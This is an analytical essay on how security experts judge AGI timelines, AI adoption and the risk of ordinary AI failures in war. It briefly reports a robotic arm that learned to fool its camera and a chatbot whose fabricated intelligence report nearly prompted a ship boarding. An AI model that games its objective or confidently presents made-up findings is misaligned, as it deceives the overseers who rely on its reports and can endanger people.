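In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) noted that Leopold Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on the thesis of his essay *Situational Awareness*. Kannegieter worried that leaders who believed they had three years to win an existential race could justify almost anything, as leaders had during the red scares.

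In CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis, who directed the think tank's technology program, treats fear of AI as the latest in a series of mistaken panics, such as a 1964 magazine's announcement that the age of famine had begun and the belief that the earth could not support four billion people. He thinks nuclear war, the only technological danger he accepts as existential, shaped how popular culture imagines all the others, and that companies and commentators have learned to use such fears to attract attention. He writes of those who warn about AI, "The question is not whether they are right, since they are not," and then discusses why they give these warnings.

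As that sentence shows, the argument is flawed on its own because Lewis explains why people hold a false belief without first showing that it is false. His list of panics doesn't show this either, because he chose it from predictions that failed. It even includes a warning about the next pandemic, on the grounds that Covid-19 killed only 7 million people.

AI companies' motive to exaggerate is a reason to discount their claims, but it is hard to know by how much. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) offers a rough measure by comparing forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, as things they expected within six months took between six and 18. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events and no obvious stake in AI, had underestimated the pace of progress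 by more than any other expert group. Todd is hardly neutral, having argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, though he judges his own forecasts to have been too slow as well. His comparison covers short-range predictions, so the same discount may not apply to claims about superintelligence, but it doesn't support dismissing the companies' claims entirely.

Some of the people who warn about AI have also given up jobs or risked money to do so. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about its dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, was prepared to lose his OpenAI shares rather than sign a promise not to criticize the company. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, which would reduce demand for data centers. They may still enjoy the attention, as Lewis would point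 out, but commercial motives do not explain their warnings well.

Skeptics have interests too. Military officers naturally like to hear that war will always need officers. Avi Goldfarb, Lindsay's frequent coauthor, has an interest on the other side. He has disclosed that he works with a program for start-ups, some of which want to sell AI to the defense industry. He still helped write the most careful account of why AI won't replace soldiers.

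### Cheap prediction and scarce judgment

That account is the serious theory behind Lindsay's jokes. *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2020), a Brookings essay, sets it out, and *Prediction and Judgment* (2021) gives the full version in *International Security*. The theory applies an idea from economics, Goldfarb's field. When a good gets cheaper, people want more of what they use with it, so cheaper bread raises demand for butter. Modern AI lowers the cost of prediction in the statistical sense, which means using available information to fill in missing information. Recognizing a face and translating a sentence are both predictions in this sense. Cheaper prediction makes good data and human judgment more valuable because they are used together with it.

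A decision needs data, a prediction, a judgment and an action. Judgment here means only deciding what each outcome is worth. Whether AI can take over a task then depends on how much relevant data exists and how hard the judgment is.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Judgment easy to define** | Machines have the advantage, as in logistics | Automation is risky, as in targeting errors |
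| **Judgment difficult** | People and machines work together, as in intelligence | People have the advantage, as in strategy and command |

A targeting decision shows how the parts fit together. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic follows from the theory's definitions. A drone films a covered truck on a road outside a town. Using data from the video, some radio intercepts and records of earlier trucks, an AI system predicts a 90 percent chance that the truck carries a rocket launcher and a 10 percent chance that it carries a family. Somebody must then weigh the harm of killing the family against the benefit of destroying the launcher. At these odds, a strike makes sense only if the harm would be less than nine times as great as the benefit.

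The video doesn't determine that ratio. A commander whose city comes under rocket fire every night might put it at five and strike. Given the same video and the same prediction a week before ceasefire talks that killing a family would wreck, that commander might put it at fifty and hold fire.

Better AI helps, since at 99 percent confidence even the cautious commander would strike. But it also creates more decisions. A system that monitors a whole province may report a hundred trucks a day where analysts used to find two, and each one requires a judgment about that road on that day. People can make some judgments in advance. For example, a ship's captain can order the defenses to shoot down any missile coming straight at the ship, and the machine can apply that decision many times. Goldfarb and Lindsay think few problems in combat are this clear-cut. They expect junior soldiers to need more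 political sense as well as more technical skill.

The enemy can also adapt. If the system gets good at finding launchers in covered trucks, the other side will move them in ambulances, or cover many harmless trucks. The 90 percent figure came from last month's trucks and may no longer hold. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect opponents to attack judgment too, through disinformation and by presenting targets that divide an army from its public. They conclude that AI could make wars longer and less decisive, whereas many commentators expect faster ones. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Lindsay added that commercial AI succeeds with the help of orderly institutions, which war often lacks. A bank's fraud detector, for instance, can learn from customers who report false charges, but nobody on a battlefield reliably reports which trucks were harmless.

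Goldfarb and Lindsay's theory fits the AI that armies were buying in 2020, but it is a poor argument that AGI is impossible because they set AGI aside at the start. They described recent progress as better prediction, not progress "toward automating or surpassing the human mind". The dispute over AGI is about whether that description will remain true.

The line between prediction and judgment is also less firm than it looks, because part of judgment can itself be predicted. A model given the rules of engagement and a commander's last thousand decisions could estimate what ratio the commander would choose for the truck. The commander could overrule the model, but might rarely do so after it had made a few hundred good estimates.

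In the 2025 essay, Lindsay gives a deeper reason for thinking this has a limit, taken from the philosopher John Haugeland, who wrote in 1979 that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn". People who go to war are ready to kill and die for something, while a machine has nothing at stake. This may well be true of today's models, and it is a strong reason not to let one decide whether a family in a truck should die. But it doesn't limit what a machine can do, since chess programs win without caring about winning. Nor does indifference make a capable machine safe. Many AI safety researchers fear something like a machine that plans brilliantly and cares about nothing.

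### Mueller's three fallacies

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, where Lindsay also teaches, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in 2025. He argues that fear of AGI depends on three fallacies. The first is that a machine can have a general, unlimited intelligence, when any machine is built for particular purposes. The second is that machines have human-like goals and a wish to survive. The third is that superior intelligence would bring unlimited power over physical resources and social institutions.

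The objection about generality is weaker now that single models can write software, prove theorems and summarize intelligence reports. The usual warning also doesn't require unlimited intelligence, only enough to outperform people at the work that matters. The charge of anthropomorphism applies to much loose talk about AI, but a system can pursue the wrong aim without wanting anything, as a robotic arm did when it learned to fool its camera. Mueller's point about power is much harder to answer, because a machine that designed a perfect weapon would still need a factory to make it, and the people who own factories and armies have their own plans. Security scholars who disagree with Mueller on other matters tend to make the same point.

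### What happened to the doubts about capability

Lindsay calls the data on AI progress "highly interpreted and contested". Kannegieter had argued more specifically in 2024 that language models match patterns and cannot reason about anything outside their training data. The best AI score on a set of abstract puzzles was then 43 percent, against a human average of 84, and GPT-4 multiplied five-digit numbers correctly less than 10 percent of the time. He also expected a shortage of good data and saw no way to stop models from making things up. He did not think any of these problems was unsolvable, but wrote that solving them would take new tools and more time than a 2027 date for AGI allowed.

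Recent results in mathematics undercut the claim about reasoning. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof came out on November 20, 2026, as 17 million lines of code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs. OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, another major prize problem, in September. No model could have copied these proofs from its training data, because nobody had written them. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

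These results also bear on Lindsay's view of chatbots as bullshit machines. He suggests asking a model to argue that superintelligence is inevitable and then that AGI is nonsense, and expects it to do both with equal ease. A proof checker's verdict doesn't depend on how persuasive a proof sounds, and it accepted all 17 million lines.

But mathematics is the kind of work where Goldfarb and Lindsay would expect machines to do well, because the goal is exact and a computer can check the answer. People also still chose the direction. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting toward the final one and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Williams raises the possibility that the ability does not extend far beyond math and coding, so models could solve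 the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Kannegieter's worry about invented facts also still applies, since a proof checker cannot verify an intelligence report.

The Remote Labor Index is a better test of ordinary work. It measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2. A contractor who failed on most jobs would not last long, so the results still support the skeptics, but less so as scores rise. The index also doesn't test the hardest part of judgment, which is deciding what a project is for, because the client has already done that.

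### The new forecasts and "approximately zero"

Forecasts moved sharply in the same month, largely because of one document. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and that METR tentatively credited AI with some 80 percent of the acceleration. This is an early form of recursive self-improvement, but people were still very much involved, and Lindsay had called taking them out of the loop entirely "a big if".

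After reading it, Lifland and colleagues all concluded that a superhuman AI researcher would likely arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of an acceleration as large as the one they now inferred. That miss shows how fast AI had advanced, but it is also a reason not to trust their next forecast too much.

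The evidence for the speed-up is weaker than the headlines suggest. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) warns at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders who suspect hype cannot check it.

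Anthropic's own statement is similarly hard to interpret. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the company said in a filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. A company selling shares has a strong incentive to sound exciting, as Lindsay would say, but it also faces legal penalties for misleading investors.

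Even people who take the danger very seriously have urged some restraint. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the odds of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than even and worries that others are overreacting. The forecasts have nonetheless reached the defense press. On November 19, Defense One published Croxton (2026), *'I was seriously wrong'*, under a headline about superintelligent AI possibly arriving as soon as the following year.

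All this makes "approximately zero" very hard to defend, though it doesn't show that AGI is about to arrive. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that Lindsay is right about the nature of intelligence and that AGI is therefore impossible. If Lindsay is wrong, that person has only the technical evidence to go on, and might then think AGI by 2041 is as likely as not. The overall probability would be a tenth of a half, or 5 percent. To reach about zero, the person would have to be almost certain about a question on which philosophers have disagreed for centuries, and which Lindsay himself says he can't do justice to in a short piece. Neither Lindsay nor Mueller seems to have published a revised estimate since the autumn's results.

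### What survives

Lindsay's practical warnings are much more convincing than his estimate. He worries that leaders may start a war because they expect too much of AI, that headquarters may no longer understand their own systems, and that officers may let machines do their reading. He also fears a financial crisis if investors lose faith in AI. All of these could happen even if AGI is possible, and several would get worse if governments came to believe it was close.

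The point about political judgment also survives, at least in part. Zweibelson, writing for the Marine Corps, expects AI to exceed human cognition within a decade or less and to disrupt strategic thought immediately and totally. Like Lindsay, he uses religious vocabulary, but he does so in earnest, proposing "techno-eschatology" as a new philosophy of war. If he is right and a machine can plan campaigns better than any general staff, a government could use it to plan the capture of an island and estimate the probable losses. But whether the island is worth ten thousand lives depends on what the country values, and intelligence alone does not give anyone the right to decide that.

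That settles who ought to decide, but a president who has overruled the machine five times, and regretted it each time, may stop using the power to decide while formally keeping it. Respondents to the IST survey ranked this kind of gradual surrender among their main worries, and Lindsay's theory gives no reason to think it won't happen.

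## The case that adoption matters more than superintelligence

Someone can think AGI is possible, even fairly close, and still doubt that the first country to build it would gain much. This position seems to be more common among security experts than Lindsay's. *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster 2025) divides people who work on AI and national security into three camps. Sprinters expect AGI soon and think it will give its first owner a lasting advantage. Marathoners expect AI to spread one industry at a time, with no AGI by 2030 and perhaps none ever. Skeptics compare the AI boom to the dot-com bubble. Webster calls marathoners the dominant camp among experts in both the United States and China, though this is his impression and not a count.

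Marathoners argue that a bank, a shipyard or an army gains little from AI until the organization changes how it works, which takes years however good the model is. If so, a government that puts all its effort into reaching AGI first may be neglecting the more important task of adopting AI.

### The cost of chasing AGI

The best-known statement of this view is probably *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (2025), which Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published in *Foreign Affairs*. Horowitz is a political scientist who served as a deputy assistant secretary of defense under President Biden, and Kahn is a researcher who has also worked at the Pentagon. They wrote a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5, which they thought looked like a normal advance. In their view, the best models still had many of the problems that models had in 2022, including shallow reasoning, poor long-term memory, an inability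 to keep learning and a tendency to make things up. They concluded that superintelligence was unlikely to be imminent, a much weaker claim than Lindsay's "approximately zero".

Some of that list is out of date. Models still make things up, but one has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, so it is hard to call its reasoning shallow. The rest of the article doesn't depend on the list, because Horowitz and Kahn argue that even a transformative model would have its effects through adoption. Their examples are electricity and the combustion engine. Nikolaus Otto, a German, built the modern engine in 1876, but the American Ford Motor Company was the first to dominate the car market, through better production rather than better engines.

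The cost in the article's title is mainly an opportunity cost. Horowitz and Kahn describe a Washington preoccupied with AGI, where a congressional commission on China had called for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project and a senator had introduced a bill to give the Pentagon an AGI steering committee. To show that ordinary AI projects were failing in the meantime, they cite industry surveys in which 88 percent of pilot projects never reached production, and the consulting firm Gartner's forecast that companies would scrap 40 percent of their AI agent deployments by 2027. They fear that the United States could keep making "the world's fanciest models" and still lose ground to countries that use plainer ones better.

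Horowitz and Kahn recommend that the government teach its employees to use AI, including how to recognize automation bias. They also want it to repair its outdated data systems and spend billions of dollars on procurement, especially at the Pentagon. If a large bureaucracy can get AI to handle maintenance schedules and acquisition paperwork, private firms may see less risk in trying the same. Horowitz and Kahn would also expand a public program that gives universities computing power for research.

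This is sensible advice, but it conflicts with the pursuit of AGI less than the word "delusion" implies. Horowitz and Kahn say that officials should keep thinking about AGI, and that money for chips, research and electricity helps both goals. Most of the money for pursuing AGI also comes from outside the government. According to Webster, private AI investment in the United States was $109 billion in 2024, while the federal budget for AI research was $3.3 billion in 2025. The government could train all its civil servants without taking money from the companies trying to build AGI. Senior officials' attention is probably scarcer than money, but the article doesn't measure how much of it AGI has taken up.

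### Ding's theory of how technology shifts power

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has developed the fullest theory behind this advice. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he examines why industrial revolutions have lifted some countries above others. Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the International Monetary Fund, explains that Ding focuses on how widely a country spreads general-purpose technologies, meaning those that nearly every industry can use. By contrast, one standard explanation is that a country rises by dominating a few new industries, where being first brings outsized profits.

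Machine tools, powered machines for cutting metal to shape, show how this works. British engineers built many of the early ones. Germany had the stronger scientists and came to dominate synthetic dyes, the most advanced industry of the day. But Americans put machine tools to work in more places. Armories refined them to make guns with interchangeable parts. Makers of sewing machines needed much the same drilling and milling, so they hired mechanics who had learned it in the gun trade. Bicycle makers and then carmakers did the same. All these factories needed large numbers of competent mechanical engineers more than they needed a few brilliant ones. The United States trained them, partly in colleges that Congress had begun funding in 1862. Common standards for screw threads let a bolt from one workshop fit a nut from another. The gains took decades to appear but spread across many industries,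 and by the First World War the United States was the world's leading industrial economy.

Ding calls this combination of training and standards "skill infrastructure". He also uses it to explain why Japan never overtook the United States, as many Americans in the 1980s expected it to because it led in consumer electronics and memory chips. In his account, the United States was better at spreading computers through the rest of its economy. For AI, the equivalent of the mechanical engineer would be someone who can fit an existing model to a hospital's records or a port's cranes. Ding told the *South China Morning Post* in early 2026 that a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades would decide the technology contest between the United States and China.

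He and Allan Dafoe extended the theory to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2021), with electricity as their main case. They argue that a general-purpose technology affects military power broadly, after a long delay, and largely through the civilian economy. Electricity gave navies radio and let submarines run underwater. It also powered the factories that made shells, a benefit that an army cannot get from a laboratory because it depends on civilian industry.

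The theory has two weaknesses when applied to AI. It rests on a handful of historical cases, all involving machines that people had to learn to use, whereas advanced AI might learn to do some of that work itself. It also explains economic growth better than the effect of particular weapons. The atomic bomb changed world politics within weeks of its first test, without any diffusion. Advanced AI could spread gradually through most offices, as electricity did, and still produce a few capabilities that change world politics as quickly as the bomb did.

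Marathoners take much of their vocabulary from two computer scientists outside the security field, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* treats AI as an important technology like electricity or the internet, rather than as a path to utopia or catastrophe. It distinguishes between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to change their habits, and argues that each has its own speed limit. A hospital with an excellent diagnostic model must still test it on its own patients, retrain its nurses and find out who is liable for a missed tumor. In a later essay, which Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) summarized, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AGI is not a clear threshold that anyone could act on, since it would not have large effects until it was widely adopted.

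### A race with no finish line

The White House named its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race", and critics have attacked the metaphor as much as the plan. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out that AI competition has no endpoint like the Moon landing, which ended the space race. They argue that a country could win permanently only by conquering or crippling its rival, and that officials who want that should say so openly.

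Law professors Arbel and Tokson also argue that the leader in AI development may help its rivals by moving faster. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. The company kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had a reasoning model of its own. Other knowledge spreads through published papers, departing employees and theft. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect its model's answers and train their own models on them.

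Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that a few countries have kept their leads in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines for decades, because those technologies depend on factories and on skills that nobody can write down. This concession matters because AI also depends on chips. In *The Myth of the AI Race*, Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, rejects the idea of a single finish line, but he also reports that American firms control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10 percent. That lead won't disappear in four months. It would also help the United States in a longer competition, because running a model for millions of users takes data centers too.

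The race metaphor is convenient for the companies that build AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the head of Scale AI attended Donald Trump's second inauguration and the next day bought a full-page ad in the *Washington Post* telling him that America must win the "AI War". The metaphor can also be used to justify opposite policies. Washington restricts chip exports to stay ahead of China, but according to *The Real AI Race* (2025), the White House adviser David Sacks cited the need to win when he defended selling advanced chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

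Still, a lead can matter a great deal at certain moments, even in a contest without a finish line. The analyst Dan Wang, whom the Lowy Institute quotes, says he is skeptical only of the idea that one side could gain a decisive strategic advantage from AI, not of AI in general. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Jim Mitre, who gave the Senate testimony on AGI's five problems, count the race for AGI as one of five races and worry that the United States is in a weaker position in the other four.

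### Whether China is better at using AI

Experts who think adoption matters more than superintelligence disagree about which country is ahead. Horowitz and Kahn think China may already lead in adopting robots, and note that its AI Plus program aims for widespread use of AI across industries by 2027. According to a *Wall Street Journal* article that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Xi Jinping has said little about AGI and wants an industry "strongly oriented toward applications". Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations visited four Chinese cities in March 2026. In the podcast *The AI Trilemma* (2026), he describes cameras and robots servicing the Shanghai–Beijing bullet train, which mechanics used to crawl under. Ordinary people are adopting AI too. Fortune (2026) describes a 41-year-old human resources manager who was trying out an AI tool to screen résumés because she was afraid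 of falling behind.

Ding thinks this picture is wrong. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a post in his newsletter, he argues that China has a "diffusion deficit". It has strong cloud computing companies, but its businesses use the cloud at half the American rate, and he doubts that its army makes better use of private technology firms than the American army does.

In mid-March 2026, Americans were using OpenClaw, a popular program for running personal AI agents, at more than twice the Chinese rate, which supports Ding's argument. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that China had 85,000 active copies and the United States had 48,900, but China has about four times as many people. OpenClaw use is a poor guide to adoption in factories, where China's case is stronger. An analysis from Harvard Kennedy School attributes that strength to local governments, state-backed investors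 and manufacturers willing to put robots on the factory floor, and argues that leading in language models does not produce such a system. China could easily be ahead of the United States in factories and behind it in offices.

### What AI use looked like in 2026

By late 2026 a quarter of US businesses used AI, according to Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* reported in December. Among computing and publishing firms, more than 60 percent did. Gallup found that 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, the share of companies that reported any effect on operating profit was flat at 37 percent.

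AI adoption looks slow compared with the progress of the models but fast compared with the adoption of electricity. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors took about four decades after the first power stations to supply half of the mechanical power in American factories. A quarter of businesses were using AI about four years after ChatGPT's release. This comparison somewhat overstates how fast AI has spread, because a firm can count as a user if one employee drafts emails with a chatbot, while a factory that installed electric motors had usually committed itself to them.

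Software is a harder test for the adoption view, since programmers took up AI early and know how to use it. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. Bad code may not be the main reason releases lagged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output. The developers submitted twice as many code changes, and the share that the firm later reversed did not increase.

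A rough calculation shows how so much extra code can produce so little extra software. Suppose that a release requires coding and other work, such as deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval. AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. If releases then rise by 30 percent, coding must have been about 36 percent of the work. Even if coding took no time at all, releases would rise by only about 56 percent, because the other 64 percent of the work would take just as long. This is a simplification, since the 2.8 figure reflects a 180 percent increase, which is the top of the range, and more activity is not quite the same as faster work. But Ding or Narayanan would have predicted this pattern.

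### If AI does the adopting

The adoption view could be defeated if agents sped up the other 64 percent of the work as much as the coding. By the same calculation, releases would then rise by the full 180 percent. Ding's theory depends on skilled people being scarce and slow to train. Training a mechanical engineer took years, but a company can make as many copies of a trained model as it has computers to run. If a bank can rent an agent to fit AI into its own systems, it doesn't have to wait for a college to train someone to do it.

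There is some evidence that the skill requirement is already falling. *Alibaba and ByteDance quash human-like bots*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, which found that users' knowledge of their own field mattered more than their programming skill. If that holds generally, an accountant may be able to automate accounting without first learning to code, and many countries already have plenty of accountants.

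Mallaby, who calls the opposing view the "singularity delusion", thinks that clever agents will not remove most of the friction in adopting AI. Customers may have to consent before a company feeds their data to a model. Someone has to be liable when the model goes wrong, and departments will fight over who controls it. More intelligence will not solve these problems, because they are about consent and power. But people can choose to tolerate less friction when they are frightened. Arbel and Tokson observe that both sides in the war in Ukraine now use drones that can pick out and destroy targets without explicit human permission. An army might approve such a weapon in five weeks during an invasion, even if it would have needed five years in peacetime.

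AI companies face the least friction in adopting AI. Their work is digital, their employees built the tools, and they need nobody else's permission to use them. AI could therefore spread slowly through hospitals and ministries while it transforms the few laboratories that produce the next generation of AI. This is the strongest reply to the marathoners, and whether it holds depends largely on what is happening inside those companies.

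According to a securities filing reported by Infobae in October 2026, Claude wrote over 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions in September, and each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February, but it based that estimate on its own models' ratings. The increase in code clearly overstates the increase in progress, given how little extra software the coding boom produced elsewhere. METR's outside assessment is more informative, and it put progress on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace.

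*Decrypt* reported in October that Google DeepMind saw no significant acceleration in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. The company attributed one new model's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment. But *The News International* reported that by the end of November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

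The two companies may be measuring different things, and each has reasons to prefer its own account. Arbel and Tokson give a more general reason to expect limits. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model has tended to bring a similar-sized improvement, not a tenfold one, so each further improvement takes far more computing power than the last. Faster research would have to make up for that growing requirement, and researchers would still have to wait for chips and power plants. This is a good argument against an overnight explosion, but a few years of research at double speed would be enough to upset plans that assume decades of competition.

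Few people in this camp have publicly changed their minds. Ding repeated his view in 2026, and Horowitz and Kahn do not seem to have withdrawn theirs. In their next joint article, in February, they warned that armies were adopting AI faster than governments were cooperating over it. Think tanks have shifted more in what they choose to study. In July 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) reposted a commentary by one of its experts, *Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025). By August 2026 CNAS (2026) had published a report on how Washington should prepare for a world in which the United States, China or both have AGI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which had wanted a Manhattan Project, moved in the other direction, at least in its research. Its *Two Loops* (2026) is about how cheap, open Chinese models help to spread AI through factories and logistics. Webster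 had recommended the marathoner approach only "for now", with a readiness to sprint if conditions changed, but he did not say what evidence should trigger the switch.

### Slow adoption and dangerous models

The claim that adoption matters more than superintelligence is about strategy, namely what a country should invest in if it wants to be rich and strong in 2040. It is not a claim that the most advanced models are safe, and slow diffusion does not by itself rule out a dangerous model. A model that can break into power stations is dangerous once a single criminal group has it, even if three-quarters of businesses have never used AI.

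Several critics of the AI race still think the technology could be dangerous. Arbel and Tokson doubt that a lead in AI would last, but they call building superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it "collective suicide with extra steps". Mallaby wants a federal agency to test every frontier model before release, as regulators do with drugs and aircraft. Narayanan and Kapoor are more reassuring. They argue that an AI system gets most of its power from the roles people give it, so careful institutions can limit the harm by limiting those roles. This is reasonable for a hospital's diagnostic model, but limiting roles gives much less protection against a thief who has a copy of a model, or against a system that gains access nobody meant to give it.

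The spread of AI technology that makes a permanent lead unlikely also makes this problem worse. In April 2026 the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos model because it was so good at cyberattacks. Mallaby estimated that Chinese companies were about eight months behind, said the gap might grow to 15, and expected them to release a similarly capable model for anyone to download. Criminals would not have to wait for procurement or training before using it. A rural water company that takes two years to approve new security software would then face attackers with better AI than its defenders have.

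## The case that ordinary AI failures in war are the pressing danger

AI could help start a war if a tired analyst believed a model's wrong answer, even if nobody had built a superintelligence or used AI against an enemy. Many security experts who doubt the larger warnings about AI fear this kind of mistake most, and their reasons for doubt also explain the fear. If models still make things up, and large organizations are slow to learn how to use them, then it is alarming that armies are handing them out in the middle of wars.

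Slovic and Lin (2026) state this position plainly in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Paul Slovic is a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and Herbert Lin works on cyber policy at Stanford. They argue that AI can start a nuclear war by giving leaders false information, or by giving them true information without context and faster than they can digest it, even if it never launches a weapon, recommends a strike or intends any harm.

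### A false report about a Chinese ship

The best example so far dates from the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran. CNN first reported it on September 18 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarized CNN's findings for the shipping news site gCaptain.

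An analyst at US Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the cargo manifest of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

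The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Aircraft took off, and armed personnel got ready to board. Officials called off the operation only after they looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and discovered that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying.

The whole account comes from four unnamed people. Two of them described the preparations to board, and only one said that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not reply to CNN, and *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had no immediate comment. Nobody has said publicly which chatbot the analyst used, what the question was, or whether the answer came with a warning. These details matter because the remedy would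 be different if the chatbot gave a wrong answer confidently than if the analyst left out a caveat it had included.

The claim about a war is the weakest part. In 1993 American intelligence agencies were sure that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy shadowed it for weeks, until inspectors opened its containers in a Saudi port and found no such chemicals. China was furious, but nobody fought. A forced boarding during a war is more dangerous than an inspection that China had agreed to, so the 2026 operation could have gone much worse. Still, a bitter diplomatic crisis seems more likely than a war.

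The *Yinhe* case also shows that intelligence agencies could misjudge a Chinese cargo without AI. AI probably reduced the work needed to make the mistake. An analyst who writes such a report by hand has to find the intercepts, read them and explain how they support the conclusion, and may notice along the way that they don't. The chatbot removed most of that work but still produced a document in the format that readers take as a sign the work was done. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* lists the "illusion of validity" among four biases that can affect nuclear deterrence. Psychologists use the term for people's tendency to trust a judgment because it is coherent, even when the evidence behind it is thin, and chatbots are very good at producing coherent arguments.

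American intelligence officials knew about this weakness. Fortune (2024) reported that Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, thought generative AI should be treated as a "crazy, drunk friend", capable of insight but prone to making things up. Thousands of analysts were already using the CIA's own system, Osiris, but it ran only on unclassified and publicly or commercially available data. CNN reported that by the time of the ship episode, different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies were using different systems under different safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

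The specialists IST surveyed had worried about something similar. Fifty-five percent ranked AI-generated intelligence products that influence analysis among the top three threats from AI in information warfare. But that question was about adversaries, who might plant a forgery, whereas the report about the ship was produced internally.

### Deferring to the machine

Even trained people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it. This happens because checking takes time, the machine is usually right, and an officer who follows the system is easier to defend afterward than one who overrules it and turns out to be wrong. These pressures get stronger when there are only minutes to decide.

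Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who wrote the *Foreign Affairs* article against chasing AGI, also ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a security setting. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy. Some participants then received advice from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this tendency leveled off among those who knew the most. Participants' reliance on the advice also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

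This suggests that a two-hour training course could make an officer worse at using AI, by making them more confident without teaching them enough to question it. The experiment does not establish this, because Horowitz and Kahn could not randomly assign knowledge of AI, and people who had some may differ from the others in other ways. The participants were also members of the public, and their mistakes had no real consequences. A professional air defense crew might do better, though the Patriot crews who shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 were professionals.

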